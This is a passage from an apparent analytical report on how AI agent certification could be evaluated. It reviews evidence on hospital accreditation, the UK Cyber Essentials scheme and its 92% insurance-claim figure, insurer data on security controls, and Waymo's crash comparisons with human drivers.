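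The increase is relative to the hospitals' earlier trend. Accredited ministry hospitals averaged 14.2 deaths per 1,000 discharges before accreditation and 13.2 after it, but the rate had been falling quickly and the model predicted an even lower one. The estimate also comes from only one of the study's two methods. The other, which compared accredited hospitals with a matched group over time, showed no significant change in overall deaths. Both methods showed an increase in deaths among diabetes patients when the analysis included all public hospitals.

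Gutiérrez and colleagues doubt that accredited hospitals started to receive sicker patients, partly because deaths from heart attacks, which are always serious, also went up, and partly because few patients knew which hospitals were accredited. They put more weight on the scheme's design. Only accredited hospitals could treat members of a public insurance programme, and the programme's payments went to the state governments. States therefore had a strong reason to get their hospitals accredited, but the hospitals had no guarantee of extra funds. The health ministry ran the accreditation itself, and some hospitals may have passed by borrowing staff and equipment.

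However, the link to insurance also makes the estimate hard to interpret, because accreditation allowed a hospital to treat a new group of patients. A change in its death rate could come from accreditation or from the new patients. Ownership also differed, as about 90% of accredited hospitals belonged to the ministry or the states, compared with fewer than half of the others. The study is therefore weak evidence that accreditation caused deaths, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. It also illustrates how an organisation can gain more from passing an inspection than from improving when its funding depends on the certificate.

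### Centres of excellence for weight-loss surgery

From 2006, Medicare paid for weight-loss surgery only at hospitals that one of two professional organisations had certified as centres of excellence. Complications among Medicare patients then fell from 12% to 8%, according to the medical news site MDedge's report on a conference talk by the surgeon Justin Dimick. A certifier could have presented this as a one-third reduction.

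But complications among other patients, whom the rule did not cover, fell from 7% to 5% over the same period. Subtracting this change leaves a possible benefit of 2 percentage points. If the Medicare patients' complication rate had instead fallen by the same proportion as the other patients' rate, it would have reached 8.6%, which would leave a possible benefit of 0.6 points.

Dimick and colleagues published the full analysis in 2013 as *Bariatric surgery complications before vs after implementation of a national policy*, using records of 321,464 patients in 12 states. Outcomes had started to improve before the rule, and surgeons were moving to safer operations. After accounting for both trends, they found no significant benefit from the rule. The estimated risk of a complication was 14% higher after the rule, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% lower to 33% higher. Certified and uncertified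 hospitals also had similar complication rates after adjustment.

Hospitals preparing for certification may have improved care for all their patients, including those the rule did not cover. The comparison group would then have shared the benefit, and the comparison would have understated it. But this would not explain why certified hospitals did no better than uncertified ones. Medicare dropped the requirement in 2013.

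### Stroke centres and distance from home

Studies with stronger designs can also find evidence in favour of a scheme. *Association Between Stroke Center Hospitalization for Acute Ischemic Stroke and Mortality* (Xian, Holloway and colleagues, 2011) covered 30,947 patients in New York State, which designates some hospitals as stroke centres. Within 30 days, 10.1% of patients at stroke centres had died, compared with 12.5% at other hospitals.

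This gap could have arisen because healthier patients went to stroke centres. The researchers therefore used distance from home as an instrument, since people who live closer to a stroke centre than to another hospital are more likely to be treated there. This method gave an estimated benefit of 2.5 percentage points, almost the same as the simple gap.

They also tested the method on heart attacks, which a stroke programme should not affect much. The simple comparison again favoured stroke centres, with 10.5% of heart-attack patients dying there and 12.7% elsewhere. This difference almost disappeared after the correction, so the simple comparison had been misleading for heart attacks. The benefit for stroke patients remained after the correction.

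The study supports taking stroke patients to designated hospitals, but it doesn't show that designation made those hospitals better. They may have had more specialists and more experience with strokes before the state designated them. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same hospitals before and after designation, alongside hospitals that were never designated.

### Surprise visits and a randomised trial

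Patients do not know when the Joint Commission will inspect a hospital, so those admitted during an inspection should be much like those admitted just before or after it. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this to compare death rates at 1,984 hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after, a difference of about one death per 560 patients. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%, according to The Hospitalist's *We Are Not Done Changing*.

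This study is some of the best evidence that accreditors can affect death rates. The effect probably occurs because staff are more careful when someone is watching, but the death rate returned to its earlier level when the surveyors left. The same hospitals were accredited in all of these weeks, so the study does not measure any lasting benefit of accreditation.

A Danish trial found that surveyors were no better at detecting problems on unannounced visits than on announced ones, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. But Australia now requires short-notice assessments at all its hospitals.

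The review by Hussein and colleagues included only one randomised trial, *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003). The trial randomly assigned 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, either to enter an accreditation programme or to wait. Compliance with the accreditor's standards rose from 38% to 76% in the hospitals that entered the programme, and from 37% to 38% in those that waited. But separate indicators of quality, such as patient satisfaction, hardly differed between the groups, apart from nurses' opinions of the care. With only 20 hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is strong evidence that an organisation can get much better at meeting a standard without a similar improvement in what the standard is meant to achieve.

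### What carries over to AI

AI certifiers will probably find it easier to show better procedures than fewer incidents. Certified operators may test their agents more often, keep fuller logs and respond to complaints faster. These improvements would be worthwhile, but the hospital studies give little reason to assume that incidents will fall by a similar amount. A certifier that reports a large rise in compliance should also report what happened in a sample of real conversations.

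AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every three months. If operators watch their agents more closely around those dates, as hospital staff seem to do during an accreditation visit, results from those weeks will look better than results from the rest of the year. An assessor can avoid this by sampling conversations from random dates.

Widespread certification will also make its effect harder to measure. In the study by Lam and colleagues, accredited hospitals treated 96% of the patients, and most of the unaccredited hospitals were small and rural. If large customers demand AI certificates, the uncertified agents may be mostly small or unusual. Certifiers can help by publishing detailed scores, so that researchers can check whether agents with better scores have fewer incidents, as they did with Danish hospitals.

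In other ways, hospitals are much easier to study than AI agents. A death is hard to overlook, and official records include it whether or not the hospital is accredited. Researchers also know how many patients each hospital treated and what illnesses those patients had. There are no comparable records for AI agents, and serious incidents involving them are probably much rarer than deaths among hospital patients.

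Rarity alone greatly increases the sample needed. Detecting the gap between death rates of 10.2% and 10.6% takes about 91,000 patients in each group, ignoring the similarity between patients at the same hospital. Medicare has records of millions of patients. Detecting the same proportional gap in a yearly incident rate of 1% would take about a million AI deployments in each group.

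## What studies of security certification and cyber insurance found

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against common attacks from the internet: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and an outside assessor reviews its answers. For the Plus certificate, outsiders also test the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

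The government says certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. That insurance comes free with the certificate. AIUC could one day publish a similar figure for the AI agents it certifies and insures.

### Where the 92% comes from

The minister Clark said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, that the government had always believed the scheme improved security, but "we can now prove that it does". Clark's evidence was the 92% figure, which comes from the provider of the free insurance, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC runs the scheme with the science ministry, DSIT.

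DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites an earlier, lower figure from an NCSC report. Based on claims from 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The change from 80% to 92% means that the claim rate of certified organisations, relative to uncertified ones, fell by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.08. This could be a real improvement, chance, or a change in who was compared, and the government does not seem to have explained it.

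NCSC's 2025 brochure *Cyber Essentials* repeats the same number but applies it to organisations with the scheme's "controls in place", a different group from those with certificates. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of British businesses said they had controls in all five areas, while fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. An insurer that knows only which clients are certified cannot tell which of the others have the controls.

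In February 2026, the UK government's press release *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* said that certified organisations had made 92% fewer claims "last year", "proving it works". Either the insurer found the same percentage as before, or someone reused the old figure for a new year. The press release also changed the statistic from the chance that an organisation claims to the number of claims. Certified organisations are so few that, if every organisation were insured and equally likely to claim, they would make about 99% fewer claims than the rest.

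### What a reader would need to believe it

| Information needed | What is public |
|---|---|
| Number of policies and claims in each group | Apparently nothing |
| Size and industry of both groups | Free cover is limited to organisations with turnover under £20 million; nothing on the uncertified group |
| Why uncertified organisations had the policy | Apparently nothing |
| Whether holders of free cover know that they can claim | Some indirect evidence |
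| Period covered | 2022 for the 80%; unclear for the 92% |

As with HITRUST's breach rate, the percentage means little without the counts. For example, one claim among 10,000 certified policyholders and five among 4,000 uncertified ones would give a 92% lower claim rate for the certified group, but the 95% range for that reduction would be from 28% to more than 99%.

The free policy comes with the certificate, so organisations in the uncertified group must have got the same policy another way, presumably by paying for it. Organisations that pay for insurance may expect to need it, and some may already have suffered an attack. They are also more likely to remember the policy when something goes wrong than organisations that got it free.

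By contrast, holders of the free cover may forget they have it. *Cyber Liability Insurance*, by IASME, the company that delivers the scheme, explains that to claim they have to ring the insurer, AIG, and give a policy number that is on a separate document, not on their Cyber Essentials certificate. *Cyber Insurance* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that in the government's 2025 survey of businesses, 20% of the people responsible for security did not know whether their organisation had cyber insurance.

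The free policy also pays no more than £25,000. Some certified organisations told DSIT's evaluators that they already had a larger policy. They would probably claim on that one after a serious attack, so the provider of the free cover might never hear about the attack.

One reason to expect the opposite is Muncaster's report that insured businesses often thought a claim was not worthwhile, partly because their premiums might rise. A possible rise should matter less to an organisation that pays no premium.

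Differences in claiming can be treated like differences in detection. Suppose that paying customers claim for 60% of the losses their policy covers, and holders of free cover for only 15%. The true rate ratio is then

0.08 ÷ (15% ÷ 60%) = 0.32

Certified organisations would have 68% fewer losses rather than 92% fewer. If holders of free cover claimed for only 5% of their losses, the gap would almost disappear.

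A gap this wide is hard to explain by a single hidden difference between the groups. Its E-value is about 24, so to explain the gap, a factor such as poor management would have to be about 24 times as common among uncertified policyholders and make claims about 24 times as likely. But the effects of several smaller differences can multiply. If the uncertified policyholders were three times as likely to suffer a loss because they were larger, and four times as likely to claim for it, they would claim 12 times as often even if certification did nothing. A threefold difference due to size is plausible, since the insurer Coalition's largest clients claim almost five times as often as its smallest.

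Certified organisations probably have fewer costly breaches than similar uncertified ones, since the five controls block well-known methods of attack. But there is too little public evidence to estimate the difference, let alone prove that certification caused it.

The government cannot check the 92% figure against its own records either. In December 2025, a member of parliament asked how many organisations that had reported cyber incidents had adopted Cyber Essentials beforehand. The minister replied in a written answer, *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), that the government knows which organisations are certified but has no data on whether they reported an incident, and then cited the 92%. The insurer could settle much of the question by publishing the number of policies and claims in each group, broken down by turnover.

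### What the government's evaluation measured

On the day of Clark's speech, the government published DSIT's evaluation, which the research firm Pye Tait carried out. Between October and December 2023, Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held the certificate and 516 that had never held it.

The evaluators chose to compare users of the scheme with non-users because it was faster than surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later. They decided against measuring how much the controls reduce successful attacks, since attacks may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. Most of the results therefore concern opinions of the scheme. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection.

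Such answers are weak evidence because organisations that had never been certified rated their own understanding and confidence about as highly. The evaluation attributes this to overconfidence among the uncertified organisations. That may be right, but then the certified organisations' confidence should be discounted too.

The two samples were also recruited differently. Certifiers emailed the survey to their own clients, and nobody knows how many received it. For the comparison group, interviewers rang 8,845 organisations and completed 491 interviews, a response rate of 6%. The evaluators weighted the comparison group to match the users by size and by nation within the UK, but did not match the groups more closely than that.

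In the evaluation, users rated how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without certification, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, and the most common answer for every control was 10. Taken literally, these ratings imply that certification changed little. The evaluation suggests that users may have been security-minded from the start, or may overestimate what they would have done without certification.

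The interviews support the second explanation in at least some cases. A large company said that Cyber Essentials led it to notice 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found that it already met about 90% of the basic requirements, but it also fixed problems found during the outside assessment for the Plus certificate. Average ratings can easily hide such improvements, because an attacker may need only one neglected group of machines.

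About a third of users (35%) first became certified mainly because government contracts required it. Self-selection by careful organisations is therefore a less complete explanation of any difference between certified and uncertified organisations. Researchers could use the contract rule as an instrument if they had incident data for suppliers it covered and suppliers it did not. It is unclear how much customers have driven certification since then. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the government as saying that no organisation sought a certificate in the past year because a customer had asked for one. That is hard to reconcile with the evaluation, in which users said that a third of their recent contracts had required certification.

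### More attacks and fewer claims

The evaluation also cites a survey by the research company Britain Thinks, in which half of certified organisations said they had been targeted in the past 12 months, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. A critic of the certifier could use this survey to report that certified organisations suffer twice as many attacks, while the government reports that they make 92% fewer insurance claims.

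Both figures can be right, because the survey counted attempts that people noticed, while the insurer counted losses that people claimed for. The evaluation warns that attacks can appear to increase when people have only become better at noticing them. Sixty-four percent of users said certification had made them better at identifying a common, unsophisticated attack. One organisation said it now recorded more incidents but fewer got through its defences.

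Laboratory tests avoid the problem of awareness but have other limitations. Such and colleagues (2019) drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random and checked them against the networks of four hypothetical companies. The five controls fully blocked 69% of the relevant vulnerabilities and partly blocked another 29%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, a review of research on security controls (Woods and Seymour, 2024), explains that this does not mean the controls stop 98% of attacks, because real attackers pick the weaknesses that give the best return for their effort, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. Such and colleagues also assumed that companies install security updates promptly, which many do not.

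The NCSC's brochure has more promising evidence from real use. St James's Place, a financial company, asked more than 2,800 businesses in its partner network to get the Plus certificate, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents since. Because the company asked its whole network to certify, self-selection is less of a problem than in most of these figures. But the brochure gives no counts, dates or comparison group. If St James's Place had introduced the requirement in randomly chosen regions first, the rollout could have been one of the best studies of security certification.

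The British government now has a similar opportunity. In November 2026, it introduced a 75% discount on certification for small and medium-sized businesses, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). Some suppliers of large companies will get certified for free. If more suppliers apply than there are free places, a lottery would let researchers compare winners with losers.

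The discount could also attract less careful organisations, which would make the 92% out of date. Muncaster reports that nearly three quarters of the 46,245 basic certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026 were renewals. The scheme will probably not filter out careless newcomers, since its failure rate is only 1.1%, according to the NCSC.

### Organisations that improve security after an attack

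A comparison can also go wrong because incidents lead to certification. Here is an invented case in which certification has no effect. Of 1,000 companies, 100 suffer an attack during the year. Afterwards, 20% of these get certified, compared with 5% of the other 900. At the end of the year, a survey asks each company whether it is certified and whether it was attacked in the past 12 months:

| | Attacked | Not attacked | Share attacked |
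|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Uncertified | 80 | 855 | 9% |

Certified companies appear 3.6 times as likely to suffer an attack, but every attack on them happened before they were certified, a pattern economists call reverse causation.

Companies do react to attacks in this way. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, a workshop paper by Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), compares each of 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not been attacked. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock the victim's data and demand payment. The comparison covers the security products that each organisation had installed in 2018 and 2022.

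| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product categories covered, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

The two groups had almost equally broad protection before the attacks. Four years later, the attacked organisations had clearly broader protection, and both differences are statistically significant. In the 2022 data alone, organisations with more protection were more likely to have suffered an attack. The study cannot show how well anyone used these products, and a company that kept an attack secret could be in the wrong group.

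Organisations seem to react most to serious incidents. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organisations over time, found that those hit by an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to improve their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls. Organisations with only minor incidents showed no clear change. A certifier that counts only serious incidents may therefore face more reverse causation than one that counts all incidents. It can avoid this problem by recording when each incident happened and when each client began to prepare for certification.

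### An attempt to correct for it in Israel

Many surveys lack these dates. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to solve the problem with an instrumental variable. They used a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021, which 81% of the 2,500 selected companies completed. Each company reported which of 20 precautions it used and whether it had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

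The analysis covers the 993 companies that knew about security directives the Israeli government published in 2017. Of these, 39% said they had fully implemented the directives, and Gandal and colleagues used this answer as the instrument. Companies that followed the directives probably took their precautions before the period in which the survey counted attacks.

The correction reversed the result. These are the estimated changes in a company's chance of having to handle an attack, after adjustment for size, industry and use of the internet:

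| | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional precaution | 2.3 points higher | 4.7 points lower |
| All six basic precautions | 9.5 points higher | 37.9 points lower |

The six basic precautions include strong passwords, prompt updates and a second step when logging in. For large companies with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services, the corrected estimate implies that having all six reduces the chance of an attack from 80% to 42%.

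This is an unusually large effect, and it comes from a small difference. After adjustment, companies that had implemented the directives were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic precautions. The estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had to handle an attack. Dividing one by the other gives the effect:

5.8 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 38 points

The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% range runs from about 81 points lower to 5 points higher, and the result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

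The instrument is questionable because companies chose whether to implement the directives. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance reduces attacks only through the precautions in the survey. But a vigilant company may also train its staff better or investigate warnings sooner. If such habits accounted for half of the 5.8 points, the estimated effect of the six precautions would fall to 19 points.

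In the study by Gandal and colleagues, among companies with all six basic precautions, 47% of those that had implemented the directives had to handle an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since the second group probably contains more companies that took precautions after an attack. But we would see the same gap if vigilant companies were safer for other reasons.

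The study acknowledges that its instrument is imperfect, because some companies may have implemented the directives in response to an attack. It calculates that this would make the estimated benefit too small. Other biases could make the estimate either too large or too small, so the study is better evidence that precautions reduce attacks than of how much they reduce them.

The survey has two other limits as evidence about certification. It counted unsuccessful attempts as well as breaches, and only about 10% of the companies that had handled an attack reported harm. It also asked about precautions, not certificates, so the result is relevant to certification only to the extent that certification leads companies to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken.

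Direct evidence on certificates is scarcer. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 had mixed effects on technical security. DSIT's evaluation included 53 organisations certified to this standard but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. ISO/IEC 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, certifies a management system, and an organisation with a good management system can still have basic technical gaps.

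### Which protections go with fewer claims

Insurers and brokers can link what clients say about their security to what later happens to those clients. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of security controls in real organisations, 11 of them from industry. The two protections that stood out were reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unused connections, and installing security updates quickly.

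The insurance broker Marsh compared clients with and without particular protections:

| Protection | Times less likely to claim | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (switching off what the organisation does not need) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Strict control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training for staff | 1.76 | 43% |
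| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second step when logging in) | 1.44 | 31% |

On the same scale, the British government's 92% would be 12.5, more than twice the figure for the most effective protection in the table. Five controls together may protect better than one, but a gap this large is another reason to ask how the insurer chose its comparison group.

The result for multi-factor authentication is surprising, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of an account being taken over by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations lose much of this benefit when they introduce it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. If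 they are right, a certifier that only checks whether a control exists will miss much of what makes organisations safer. An AI certifier, for instance, would have to check how often the employees who approve refunds catch bad ones, not just whether refunds need approval.

Other insurers report similar differences. Coalition found that clients using software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim. At-Bay reported claim frequencies of 0.19% for clients that ran their own Microsoft email server, 0.14% for those using Microsoft's cloud email, and 0.07% for those using Google's. But clients that use Google's email may also be smaller or have simpler systems. Insurers may also count claims differently. At-Bay's overall frequency was 0.12%, less than a tenth of what Coalition reported for 2025.

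Most of these studies compare two groups without establishing why they differ. Marsh looked at each protection separately, so organisations with good security in general could make every protection on the list look effective. In another study in the review, for example, organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked data, so organisations that used it were probably also better prepared in other ways, such as keeping usable backups.

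A company's size can predict security incidents better than its security measures do. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the statistical model explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re likewise found that revenue was the best predictor of claims.

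The way insurers collect data also limits what they can learn. Questionnaires cover an organisation's internal practices, but clients may give flattering answers. Internet scans avoid this problem but cover only systems visible from outside. Companies are also unlikely to publish evidence that their own products don't work. Commercial studies often omit details of their methods, and some don't report how many organisations they covered.

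Woods and Seymour nevertheless find the main conclusions credible, partly because those conclusions do not favour anything the industry sells. Closing unused connections and installing updates mostly takes staff time. Several studies agree on these two protections, and there is a clear technical reason why they should work. A certifier's figure would likewise be more convincing if different insurers found similar results and if the largest reductions were in the incidents that the standard is meant to prevent.

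### Claims compared with lists of incidents

Insurance claims data have several advantages over public lists of incidents for testing a certificate. An insurer knows how many policies it sold and how long each was in force, so it can calculate loss rates instead of only counting losses. If certified and uncertified clients have the same policy, the same definition of a covered loss applies to both. Clients have a financial reason to report a loss, and the insurer has a reason to check it. Insurers usually ask about security before a policy begins, so they can tell whether a protection or certificate came before the loss, which reduces the problem of reverse causation.

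The main drawback of insurers' data is that it covers only their own clients. In the British government's 2025 survey, 45% of businesses said they were insured against cyber risks, but only 7% had a policy specifically for those risks. Insured organisations may be more careful or more exposed than others.

Insurers also hear little about small losses, because most policies have a deductible, the part of a loss that the client pays itself. Suppose that a group of 1,000 certified operators and a group of 1,000 uncertified operators each have 100 incidents in a year, and that the deductible is $10,000. If 15 incidents in the certified group and 30 in the uncertified group cost more than that, the insurer will see 50% fewer claims from the certified group, although both had the same number of incidents. Limiting the damage is a benefit, but it differs from preventing incidents. If the insurer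 rewards certified clients with a lower deductible, the comparison becomes misleading, because they will claim for losses that other clients bear themselves.

The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, cites a global study in which cyber policies covered 92% of the reported losses that might have fallen under them. (The Cyber Essentials figure is also 92%, by coincidence.) This is reassuring about insurers' willingness to pay, but it leaves out losses that clients never reported.

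Claims also measure what an incident costs the policyholder, which can be much less than what it costs everyone else. If an airline's AI agent gives 1,000 customers the wrong refund deadline and each loses $400, their losses total $400,000. The airline has nothing to claim for unless enough of them notice the mistake and demand their money back.

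## What driverless cars and medical AI show about outcome data

American law requires companies to report certain driverless car crashes and medical device failures to the government, so there are records of harm even when nobody makes an insurance claim. Both kinds of product must also meet legal requirements before the public can use them, so their records are a useful precedent for certified AI agents.

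### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

The newest comparison comes from Waymo itself, which runs robotaxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
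|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the differences between the two counts, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these. The ranges account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. A crash counts regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo car.

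The result has hardly changed as the cars have driven more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes.

The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers would have had (88 compared with 169). These crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of the human ones, so a reader who saw only the shares might wrongly think that driverless cars are especially prone to them.

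### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then makes four adjustments:

1. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.
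3. It adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo has to divide the police count by 0.68.
4. It counts the vehicles involved, not the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi with the same record as either of them would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared it with the first figure.

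Without the third adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

The definition of a crash can matter far more. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, while few drivers call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the company's description of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The result depends on which of Waymo's reported crashes are compared with the police records:

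| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 83% higher |
| Those that a person would or might have reported to the police | 64 | 68% lower |
| Only those that a person would have reported | 25 | 88% lower |

The first row is clearly an unfair comparison, and Teoh and colleagues chose the second over the third to be cautious. Their rate ratios by type of crash are:

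| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Any non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The cyclist figure shows how little can be learned from three crashes. In Waymo's newer and larger data, its cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

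The IIHS study is more independent than Waymo's, but not fully independent, because its mileage data comes from Waymo and two of its three authors have written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers.

The two studies also define the local area differently, which matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, where the human rate was 1.28 injury crashes per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes raises this to about 1.9, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same calculation gives almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. With the regional figure, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for cars that drive mostly in dense districts, but the choice of area changes the result much more than chance is likely to.

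Neither study adjusts for the time of day, because official mileage data do not record it. Both also include drunk and distracted drivers in the human benchmark, so they compare Waymo with typical human driving rather than with a sober, attentive driver. The age of human drivers' cars seems to make little difference to the comparison. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

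Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 had nobody inside. But this cannot explain most of the gap, since Waymo found a similar reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied.

### What companies have to report

These comparisons are possible because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the rules as amended in June 2025. A company that operates driverless cars has to report:

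- within five days, any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a car strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing
- by the middle of the following month, any other crash with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something

In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to continue collecting these reports for another three years. The order's main purpose is to find defects, and it has several gaps as a source of statistics. The largest is that companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, that a person might have reported to the police. But they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish the necessary mileage.

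The 2025 amendment also made the series harder to compare over time. If another driver hits a stopped robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck that does not need hospital treatment, the crash seems to fall outside both lists. If companies stopped reporting such crashes, recorded injuries would drop even if passengers were no safer. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, so it may still be reporting them.

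A legal duty does not guarantee complete reports either. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later settled with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

Crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says that federal regulators are investigating nearly 2,900 robotaxis. Reports of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses continued after Waymo changed its software to prevent this. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA has described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. If a robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the death would not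 count as a crash.

### Whether the record covers deaths

In 2016, the research organisation RAND estimated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but RAND's figure applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published results and says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. The IIHS study's data run to the end of 2024, and companies had reported no fatal crashes of driverless cars by then.

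The human drivers in that study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At this rate, they would have about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo would need to have had at most one over that distance for the difference to be statistically significant. If its cars truly had 80% fewer fatal crashes, the chance of finding a significant difference would be about 66%, which is less than the 80% that researchers usually want. With twice as many miles, it would be about 96%.

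The record is long enough to establish that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities. It cannot yet establish the same for deaths, freeways, snow or other companies' cars. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president likewise calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

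### Recalls of medical AI

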